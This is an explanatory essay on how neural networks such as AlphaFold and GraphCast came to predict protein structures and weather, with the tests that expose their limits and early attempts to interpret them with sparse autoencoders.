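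If the energy bias U is zero, the number of shapes to search is Levinthal's 3¹⁰⁰. If U is only 2kT, the number falls to 1.27¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. At ten trillion shapes a second, that search takes a few thousandths of a second. Physicists picture the energy as a funnel because, from almost any starting shape, changes that bring the chain closer to its final form tend to lower its energy. Without the bias, the energy landscape would be flat except for a single hole, which the chain would have to find by chance.

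This is a compact theory of why folding is possible. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) reviews later work that extended it to how long folding takes. But the calculation assumes that the right position of each amino acid has a lower energy, without specifying which position that is. It therefore works equally well for every protein with such a bias but doesn't predict any protein's shape.

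Computing a protein's shape from physics requires simulating the forces between its atoms. Each time step must be about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so a protein that folds in a millisecond takes 500 billion steps. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, simulated the folding of twelve small proteins on a supercomputer built for the purpose. Larger proteins need more computation because they contain more atoms and take longer to fold. The calculated forces also have to be very accurate, because a folded chain is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one. That margin is a small difference between large opposing effects, like the pressure change in Richardson's weather forecast, so a small error can make the wrong shape appear more stable.

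### A test with hidden answers

Protein modellers mostly tested their methods on structures that laboratories had already published, so they could adjust a method until it fit the known answer. In 1994 John Moult, Krzysztof Fidelis and others therefore began a blind prediction test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years.

Laboratories that are about to publish a structure tell the organisers first. The organisers release only the sequence, participants submit their predicted shapes before the structure becomes public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the structure. According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026), assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and groups that do not describe their methods get no recognition. *Progress and Bottlenecks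 for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 round, CASP16, drew more than 128,000 submissions for 101 targets. Targets are scarce because their structures must still be unpublished, and some categories have fewer than ten.

The main score for single proteins is the global distance test. Assessors lay the predicted backbone over the experimental one and measure how far each amino acid is from its true position, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Then they average four percentages:

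GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A model with 30%, 55%, 80% and 95% scores 65. A model that is right except for one arm pointing the wrong way still gets credit for the rest, whereas the arm would dominate an average error. Assessors usually treat scores above 90 as competitive with experiment, since experimental structures also contain errors.

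*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that the scores rose slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and that modellers still could not accurately predict the structures of difficult proteins. They did well mainly when they could copy the known structure of a closely related protein.

### Contacts from mutations

An idea from evolution changed this. A protein usually keeps its shape across species even as its sequence changes. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one. If a mutation makes the first one negative, the two repel each other and the protein becomes less stable. A second mutation that makes the other one positive can restore stability. Across thousands of species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart along the chain.

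Biologists had looked for such pairs since the 1990s, but correlations also arise between positions that do not touch. If A touches B and B touches C, with a correlation of 0.8 in each case, then A and C will correlate at about 0.64 without any contact. Between 2009 and 2011 several groups, among them those of Martin Weigt and Debora Marks, found ways to separate direct links from indirect ones. They fitted a formula for the probability of an entire sequence:

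P(a₁, …, a_L) ∝ exp[Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)]

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, hᵢ is the preference for each amino acid at that position, and Jᵢⱼ is the preference for each combination of amino acids at positions i and j. If the links A–B and B–C already account for the correlation between A and C, the fit leaves J for A and C near zero. The pairs of positions with the largest J are probably in contact.

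A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions, each with 400 possible combinations, so the formula has about two million unknowns. As with genomic selection, researchers needed a lot of data (often thousands of related sequences) and had to assume that most of the unknowns are small. In 2011 Marks and colleagues used the method to predict the folds of 15 proteins from a record of which mutations had survived, without calculating the forces that produce the folds. Their errors were 2.7 to 4.8 Å over most of each chain.

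DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which won the 2018 round of CASP, used a neural network to turn these evolutionary signals into predicted distances. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its total score on the harder targets as 68.3, against 48.2 for the next-best group.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

The 2020 version was a completely new network with about 93 million parameters. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen from a protein's sequence.

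AlphaFold starts with an alignment, a table of related protein sequences with one row per sequence and one column per position. Search programs build the table by looking through databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the target protein. If laboratories have solved the structures of any relatives, the network can also use a few of those.

The network also keeps a second table, the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of amino acids. For a protein of 300 amino acids, it has 90,000 entries, each a list of numbers describing how the two amino acids are related in space. The network updates both tables in 48 successive blocks. For each pair of positions, a block multiplies the numbers that describe them in each sequence and adds up the products, so it can detect positions that change together. The pair table then influences how the next block processes the alignment.

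The pair table must also describe something that can exist in three dimensions. If amino acids 1 and 2 are 5 Å apart, and 2 and 3 are 6 Å apart, then 1 and 3 cannot be more than 11 Å apart. Each block therefore updates the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles that include that pair. The designers built in this pattern of updates, but the network learned from data how to use those entries.

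The structure module then builds the shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body that can move and turn freely, and starts with all of them at the same point. Over several steps, it moves each one according to the pair table and the current positions of the others. The chain can break during these steps, which makes it easier to adjust one part without moving the rest. At the end, a conventional physics program repairs bad bonds and overlaps, but this does not improve the prediction's accuracy by the usual scores.

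Finally, the network feeds its results back in as additional input and repeats the whole process, normally three times. This step, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling, improves accuracy considerably.

The developers set the network's parameters by training it on structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then covered around 100,000 different proteins. They used a first trained version to predict some 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained the network again from scratch on those and the archive's structures. They also hid some entries in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in.

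In the 2020 round, CASP14, Jumper and colleagues achieved a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. Accuracy remained high on proteins published after the training data ended. For 3,144 of those with no close relative among the known structures, the median error was 1.46 Å. That figure covers whole chains, which are harder to predict than the separate pieces CASP scored. In a later round, the assessors could use computed structures to suggest corrections to three experimental ones.

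AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs related sequences to find roughly the right shape but can refine it without them. This led other researchers to ask whether the network had learned an approximate energy function.

### How far to trust its confidence

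AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This predicts another score, lDDT, which anyone can calculate once the true structure is known. lDDT is based on the distances from an amino acid to everything within 15 Å, and averages the percentages of them that the model has right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Training compared the network's predicted scores with the real ones. Users generally treat a pLDDT above 90 as very reliable, above 70 as a sign that the backbone is correct, and below 50 as too low for the shape to be interpreted.

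On 10,795 protein chains that were too recent for the training set, Jumper and colleagues found this relation between real and predicted accuracy:

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

Chains with a confidence of 90 therefore have an average accuracy of 88.6, and those with a confidence of 70 average 68.6, so the scores are close to calibrated. The correlation was 0.76, so confidence accounts for about 58% of the variance in accuracy, and an individual chain can be well above or below the average for its confidence. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with data from X-ray experiments and found that some parts predicted with very high confidence were wrong.

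A high pLDDT also applies only to the immediate surroundings of one amino acid. Many proteins consist of two or more compact parts joined by a flexible link, and the network may predict each part well but place them wrongly relative to each other. A second output, the predicted aligned error, covers this case. For every pair of amino acids, it estimates how many ångströms off the second would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up at the first. If the error is 2 Å within each part and 25 Å between them, a biologist can use both shapes but should ignore the angle at which they meet.

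In another CASP16 test, one group generated about 8,000 models for each target, and participants had to pick the best ones without knowing the correct structure. Models picked by AlphaFold 2's own confidence typically scored 0.02 lower than the best available model on lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1. Those picked by the best methods from outside groups scored about 0.05 lower. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude, as in earlier rounds, that outside groups have difficulty beating the prediction program's own confidence estimates.

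AlphaFold's confidence scores are less useful where two proteins touch, because there they rank predictions without giving the chance that a prediction is good enough. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, estimated that chance by matching each range of scores with how often past predictions in that range were good enough. A weather centre can correct an overconfident forecaster in the same way, as long as future cases resemble past ones.

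These scores let biologists use predictions for proteins that nobody had studied. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that decades of experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold 2's high-confidence predictions covered 58%.

### Was the folding problem solved?

Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, wrote that AlphaFold had fulfilled the half-century-old dream of predicting protein structure. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. But in a 2022 letter to *Science*, Peter Moore and three other structural biologists argued that the protein-folding problem had not been solved, because AlphaFold does not explain how a protein's sequence produces its shape.

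Part of the disagreement is about what the problem was. *An Outlook on the Complexity of Protein Morphogenesis in Health and Disease* points out that the 1961 ribonuclease paper already did two things: it showed that the chain finds its shape, and it measured how activity returned over time, as a first attempt to work out the order of events. AlphaFold 2 predicts only the final shape. The order of events matters in its own right, for example in diseases where chains misfold and clump.

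Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from AlphaFold, one for each block of the network in each pass. The final shape of an easy protein appeared within a few blocks, but the network rearranged the pieces of ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, through nearly its full depth. These structures don't show the order in which a real protein folds, because the calculation starts all the amino acids at one point and lets them pass through each other, which no real chain can do.

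Some protein sequences have two shapes, although Anfinsen's principle also assumed that each has only one. Part of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, changes from a pair of helices to a small barrel of strands when the protein is active. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues reported on hundreds of thousands of predictions for such fold-switching proteins, made with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The predictions included both shapes for only 35% of the proteins whose structures were probably in the training data, and for one of the seven proteins outside it. The confidence scores also favoured the models that missed the second shape. The researchers concluded that some of the successes came from memorised structures.

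CASP16 gave a similar result for a broader set of targets. Assessors counted partial successes for five of the ten targets that take several distinct shapes, and only one of the five included an accurate model of a shape nobody had seen before. All five had partly similar structures in the public archive. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the state of the art "very poor", though so few targets give only weak evidence of how often the methods fail.

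Other stretches of protein have no settled shape. AlphaFold 2 typically shows them as loose ribbons with very low confidence, so biologists can use a low score as a sign of disorder. A useful description of these stretches would list many shapes and how often the chain takes each one, which a single structure can't do. CASP16 tested this kind of prediction on a flexible link of just six amino acids, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

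The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, for most proteins with a single stable shape and enough known relatives, a biologist can now get that shape from a computer about as accurately as from an experiment.

### Tests with altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a common benchmark, it placed the small molecule within 2 Å of its correct position on the protein in 81% of cases, compared with 38% for the best earlier neural network. When researchers specified where on the protein the molecule binds, AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 93% of cases, while a standard physics-based program succeeded in about 60%.

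Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, tested whether these predictions depend on the forces that hold a ligand in place. They used CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it. The researchers made three versions of the enzyme, each replacing all eleven amino acids that touch the ATP. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which leaves an empty pocket. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and chemistry.

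They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four still put the ATP in its old place. With phenylalanine, some models moved it, but all remained biased towards the original pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. With the third version, the models again put the ATP roughly where it had been.

Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the researchers used physical simulations to estimate what should happen:

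| Version of CDK2 | Time the ATP stays bound in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Glycine | 42% |
| Phenylalanine | 0% |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% |

The glycine result is therefore not a clear mistake, since ATP may still bind to the empty pocket. The other two results are clear mistakes if the simulations are right. Three of the four models also kept a drug in place in altered versions of another enzyme, MEK1, although this structure was not in their training data.

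Masters and colleagues then repeated the changes on 285 proteins with AlphaFold 3 alone. The model kept more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the same position after the changes removed the binding site. It often made this error even when its confidence was high. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, the pose matched the original in 78% of cases before the changes and still did in 42 to 52% afterwards.

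The researchers suggest that this happens because a search for relatives of an altered protein returns the same sequences and structures as before, so most of the network's input does not change. The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. As the researchers replaced the chemical groups that attach a sugar to its enzyme, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket, and Chai-1 did so after the first replacement.

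Few users would ask about a protein with eleven deliberate mutations in one place, which is far outside the training range, but chemists do ask what happens when they change a drug, and doctors need to know whether a mutation will make a tumour resistant. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, list the effects of mutations among the problems that remain difficult even for single proteins. Accurate predictions on natural proteins are little evidence that a model will answer such questions correctly, and Masters and colleagues recommend checking its answers with physical simulations or experiments.

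### The results of 2024 and 2026

CASP16 showed how uneven the progress has been:

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median GDT above 90, hardly changed since 2022 |
| Protein complexes | About 0.8 out of 1 for finding the contacts between chains |
| Proteins with drug-like ligands | Median error just over 1 Å for AlphaFold 3, with many large failures |
| RNA | Poor unless a related structure is known |

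Predictions for single proteins have little room to improve, because most already agree with experiment as closely as two experiments agree with each other. AlphaFold 3 was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2, and the best groups beat both mainly by preparing better sequence alignments and generating more candidate structures.

The older methods relied on paired mutations to show where two proteins touch. This is clearest with antibodies, because an antibody and the virus it attacks have not evolved together over millions of years and so have no paired mutations. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that over 30% of the complexes were very hard, especially those with antibodies, and that each group got only about a quarter of the very hard ones right. The group that did best on antibodies combined AlphaFold with a conventional physics-based method. For RNA, the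 problem is a shortage of known structures to learn from, and the best group there also combined physics with neural networks.

Predicting how strongly a ligand binds was harder than predicting where it binds. Participants ranked compounds by binding strength, and the best rankings put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants did no better after the organisers gave them the experimental structures, so more accurate structures alone would not have improved the rankings.

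The organisers described the 2024 results as a possible plateau and designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around the weak areas: antibodies, ligands, RNA, proteins with several shapes, and proteins that are very large or have few relatives. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories at the conference in Rome, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their results. A ranking does not measure how closely the winning models matched experiment, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

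General-purpose AI agents can now attempt to predict protein structures too. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave coding agents a fixed time to do this. They did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and known structures, and much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

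## Weather forecasting by neural networks, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, neural networks trained without the equations of atmospheric physics have overtaken physical weather models on most measures of accuracy. Forecasters already had equations that worked and more than a century of experience with them. Biologists had a physical principle but could rarely calculate a protein's fold from it, so AlphaFold had little competition.

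### How GraphCast makes a forecast

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that Google DeepMind trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF makes this kind of reconstruction, called a reanalysis, by running one version of its physical model and data assimilation over decades of old observations. GraphCast uses a grid of about a million points, 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values, including temperature, wind and humidity at 37 heights, so one state of the weather is about 236 million numbers.

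The network takes the present state and the one from six hours earlier, and calculates how the weather will change over the next six hours:

X(t + 6 h) = X(t) + N(X(t), X(t − 6 h))

The network, N, first condenses the grid onto a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe, with short links between neighbours and long ones between distant points. In each of 16 layers, it updates the numbers at every point using those at the linked points, and a last step converts the result back to the grid. Each round predicts the weather six hours ahead, and the prediction is fed back in to start the next. A ten-day forecast takes 40 rounds and less than a minute on one specialised chip. The ECMWF physical model needs 1,920 steps and a supercomputer.

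Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on weather data from 1979 to 2017, which took about four weeks on 32 chips. They penalised the squared error of its predictions, first over a single step and later over 12 consecutive steps (three days). The network has 36.7 million parameters, less than a sixth of the number of values that describe the weather at one moment. It is therefore too small to store past weather and look up the closest match, as the Meteorological Office did with its old index of maps, so it must contain some more general rule for how weather changes.

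### From the first comparisons to daily use

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3% of them. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the combinations that remained after the two highest levels were excluded.

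Some of this advantage could have come from blurring. A network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If the wind is equally likely to be 20 or 60 km/h, a forecast of 40 has an average squared error of 400, compared with 800 for a forecast of 60, even though the wind will never be 40. GraphCast's forecasts grow smoother with lead time for this reason, while HRES always produces a single sharp forecast and is penalized whenever it puts a storm in the wrong place. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that gave the best score, and GraphCast still scored better on 88.0% of the targets.

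Google DeepMind's next model, GenCast (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023), produced ensembles of forecasts. It starts from random noise and refines it in stages into one possible state of the weather 12 hours later. Different noise gives a different member of the ensemble, and each member stays sharp. GenCast took eight minutes to produce 15-day forecasts and beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

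A later model, WeatherNext 2, learns from a score for whole probability distributions:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that, for example, the temperature will be at most z. The second term is 1 if the actual temperature x was at most z, and 0 if it was higher. The squared difference between them at each z is a Brier score. The full score adds these up over every possible threshold, and forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected total.

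Weather centres now run neural networks every day alongside their physical models. ECMWF introduced its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) as a single forecast in February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025). Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller than the physical model's in forecasts several days ahead. For rain, the improvement is equivalent to half a day to a day of extra lead time, which would have taken five to ten years at the old pace of about one day per decade.

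The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with an AI model that produces a single forecast. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a further-trained version of a Google DeepMind model. NOAA's new AI ensemble stays skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than its physical ensemble, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). In NOAA's early tests, a hybrid that pools the members of both ensembles did better than either alone, so the physical forecasts still contained information that the AI forecasts lacked.

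### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind also trained a network specifically for tropical cyclones, using both the reanalysis and a database of nearly 5,000 past storms. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the network had the lowest track error of the commonly used models in the 2025 Atlantic season, citing figures by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. It also beat the Center's official forecasts at most lead times. NOAA rated it the best model for Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica that October, and about as accurate as the official forecast. Four days before landfall, that forecast was off by no more than 11 nautical miles.

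The network did well again in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, in preliminary figures to 6 September, the network's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. The Center's forecasters could see the network's output, but they move a predicted track gradually because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. The network's track for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, at first jumped far more than theirs.

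In October, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the European and American physical ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's forecasts had the landfall time right to within a few hours, and both weather centres' AI ensembles also beat their physical counterparts. These figures come from HurriLab, a company Wallace Hogsett founded. Hogsett and Franklin co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model, but anyone with the published forecasts can check the track errors.

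Wind strength has been harder to predict. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF's network underestimated the peak winds of tropical cyclones by almost 29 knots on average in 2025. It attributes this to the 28 km grid, which is too coarse for the core of a storm, and to the smoothing that comes from training on squared error. A second, small network that learned the first one's typical errors cut the bias to about 2 knots on storms outside its training data. DeepMind's cyclone model also uses a 28 km grid, yet it roughly matched the official intensity forecasts in 2026. How it does this on such a coarse grid is an open research question, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

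### Tests of the learned dynamics

A network that forecasts ordinary weather well may not respond to a change as the atmosphere would. Hakim and Masanam tested this in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023), using Pangu-Weather, a network from the Chinese company Huawei. They started it from a season's average weather, which is smoother than any real day in its training data, and added one local disturbance at a time. In the atmosphere, physics limits how fast the effects of such a disturbance can spread. Nothing in the training enforces that limit, so they expected the network to produce changes all over the globe at once.

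When researchers warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C per day in a neural network weather model, a train of waves slowly spread towards the poles, as expected from theory. In a second test, a low-pressure disturbance off East Asia grew into realistic storms with fronts. In a third, they created low pressure about 5.5 km up but left the air at rest, the kind of imbalance that ruined Richardson's forecast. The air first flowed inward, then turned clockwise, and after six hours it was blowing almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure. The Earth's rotation should turn the air at roughly that rate.

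In the last test, weak low-pressure systems over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if their pressure started at least 5 hPa below that of their surroundings. When Hakim and Masanam removed all water vapour from the air, a system that had grown rapidly with vapour present died out. Real hurricanes get their energy from the heat released by condensing vapour, which no part of the network represents explicitly. The researchers judged these results by their general pattern and did not run a physical model for comparison, so the tests do not show that the sizes of the effects were right.

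The same network failed a test based on Lorenz's 1969 argument. If small eddies limit prediction, tiny differences between two starting states must grow very fast at first. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather pairs of starting states. When the two states differed by about the uncertainty in today's measurements, their forecasts drifted apart much as in a physical model, but far smaller differences grew much too slowly. Someone with only the network would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

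Scores on past weather could not have revealed this fault, because real forecasts currently start with errors too large to reveal it. Selz and Craig tested tiny errors because theory predicted how those should behave. If GraphCast has the same fault, that may help explain how Vonich and Hakim got skilful forecasts 33 days ahead by adjusting the starting states.

Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can predict storms stronger than any it has seen. They trained versions of FourCastNet, another forecasting network, on the same reanalysis, but removed all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above from one version's training data. For other versions, they removed strong storms from only one ocean. They tested each version on real Category 5 storms, the strongest class. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one that had seen only weak cyclones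 could not predict the strong ones and would have given false reassurance before a disaster. The versions that had missed strong storms in only one ocean predicted that ocean's strong storms better than it did, so the network could apply what it had learned about strong storms elsewhere.

GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, which fits this pattern if similar storms had occurred in other regions. DeepMind's success in forecasting Melissa, a Category 5 hurricane, is also consistent with it, because that network had trained on earlier storms of the same strength.

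ECMWF found a further fault in its own network. In the Hadley circulation, tropical air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at high altitude and sinks again. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the network's first version did not form this pattern properly and moved air up and down too strongly at the top of the atmosphere. The second version, introduced in May 2026, forms the pattern properly, but this did not directly improve its scores. A developer choosing between them by accuracy alone would have had little reason to prefer the corrected version. Meteorologists noticed the fault because they know what the circulation should look like.

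### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) made the most systematic case against the networks. For every grid point and calendar month, the researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the reanalysis from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, temperatures or winds over land broke those records in about 249,000 cases, 162,751 of them for heat. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network, FuXi.

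GraphCast and FuXi beat the physical model HRES at most lead times across all the weather of 2020. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES beat all three networks at almost every lead time. The networks predicted too few records, and the further the weather went beyond an old record, the more they underestimated it, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with conditions outside the training range. A physical model has no such boundary, because its equations apply in the same way whether or not the weather breaks a record.

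In October 2026, two groups of statisticians and climate scientists replied that much of this pattern would appear even with a perfect forecast of the average. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature will be either 36 or 40 °C with equal chances, and that the local record is 39. The best forecast of the average is 38, which will be 2 degrees too low on every day that breaks the record. HRES instead predicts a single possible outcome, so it sometimes predicts 40. A test restricted to record days leaves out most of the days when it gave a false alarm.

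Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by repeating the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record. HRES still performed best. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking depends strongly on the scoring method, and that all the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes once one allows for differences in calibration.

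Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, because both kinds of model then give probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, did this for heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of ECMWF's physical ensemble that they had corrected statistically, as forecasting centres usually do:

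| Ensemble | Share of heat records above every member | Records observed for each one forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physical | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF physical, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational version | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The physical ensemble predicted too few records and its corrected version too many, while both networks were close to calibrated. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% lower than the uncorrected physical ensemble's. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the ranking. However, Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to 1979 to 2017, and WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so some of the events may have been within the range of its training data.

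Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, closed that gap by using records up to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles on the extremes of 2022, raising the threshold in steps to measure performance far beyond the old records. The networks beat the physical ensemble for heat and cold in almost every comparison, and for heat their advantage grew with the margin over the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin and the forecast lead time grew. The researchers also found that changing only the dataset treated as the truth can reverse the ranking of models.

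For temperature, the newer models largely overturn the 2026 finding. Physics World reported that two of the researchers behind that finding were also testing probabilistic networks and suspected they had the same limits. Both October studies cover only one year, and predicting a local record is a weaker test than Sun's. A record July temperature for London is ordinary in Madrid, so the network may have learned from Madrid's data. Nobody has yet shown that the newer networks can predict a kind of event that is missing from the training data for every location.

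### What the networks still take from physics

A physical model filled in the gaps between measurements in GraphCast's training data. Most networks also start each forecast from an atmospheric state that a weather centre produces through data assimilation, which uses a physical model too. Because the networks learned to forecast from such states, a change in how a centre produces them can cause errors.

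In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physical model to treat sea ice and the ocean better. The new starting states were meant to be closer to the real atmosphere, but they raised the first AIFS version's errors in temperature near the ground by up to 20%. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe retraining the network with five months of test data from the new system, which removed most of the added error. In the Arctic, though, the retrained network's temperature errors against the new analysis were still up to 30% larger than the old network's errors against the old analysis, probably because the five months included little winter sea ice.

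The networks' forecasts can also violate the laws built into a physical model. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) mentions forecasts of negative rainfall and of air masses that do not balance. ECMWF now builds simple limits into the network, such as a minimum of zero for rain, but people can only add the limits they know about. A few research groups have trained networks that forecast directly from observations, without a starting state from a physical model.

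## Attempts to extract a theory from the trained predictors, 2021 to 2026

GraphCast must contain some general rules for how weather changes, and AlphaFold must contain some that relate a protein's sequence to its shape. Nobody wrote these rules, but they are in the parameters, which anyone can download. If some of the rules are short, researchers could extract a compact theory from the network, and the theory would come after the predictions, as Newton's law of gravitation came after Kepler's ellipses.

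Some researchers look inside a network for parts they recognise. Others treat its outputs as data and search for a short formula that fits them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of GraphCast's network holds 512 numbers, called neurons, at every point of the model's mesh. A single neuron rarely means anything by itself, because it takes large values in many unrelated kinds of weather. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network by its internal parts and what they cause, therefore look for meaningful combinations of neurons. They usually assume that only a few combinations are active at once.

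A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds such combinations. Write v for the 512 numbers at one point. The autoencoder computes

α = TopK[W₁(v − b)]

v ≈ W₂α + b

The first line gives a score to each of, say, 4,096 features, keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds v by adding up the 32 matching columns of the table W₂, each multiplied by its score. b is a list of 512 numbers that is the same for every v. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b until the rebuilt lists are as close as possible to the originals. Training doesn't specify what the features should represent, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to by checking where and when it is active.

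### Weather features in GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather, recorded the eighth of its 16 layers, and trained autoencoders on the resulting 2.4 billion lists. To look for a tropical cyclone feature, they used weather maps on which volunteers had outlined the cyclones. They scored each feature by

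F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of the feature's marked points that lie in a cyclone, and R is the share of all cyclone points that the feature marks. If cyclones cover 100 points and a feature marks 100 points, 48 of them in a cyclone, then P, R and F1 are all 0.48. The best of the 4,096 features had an F1 of 0.48, and the best single neuron had an F1 of 0.01. Only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so 0.48 is far better than chance. The best feature followed individual storms, such as Hurricane Ida in 2021, and was active in every ocean where cyclones form.

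The results were less impressive for other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, a single neuron scored 0.30, close to the features' scores. For blocking highs, the stationary pressure systems behind many heatwaves, no feature scored above 0.1.

Two other features grew and shrank over the year with the sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables. But they showed only a correlation. The network receives the time of year as an input, and a feature that combined the season with cold polar air would also track the ice.

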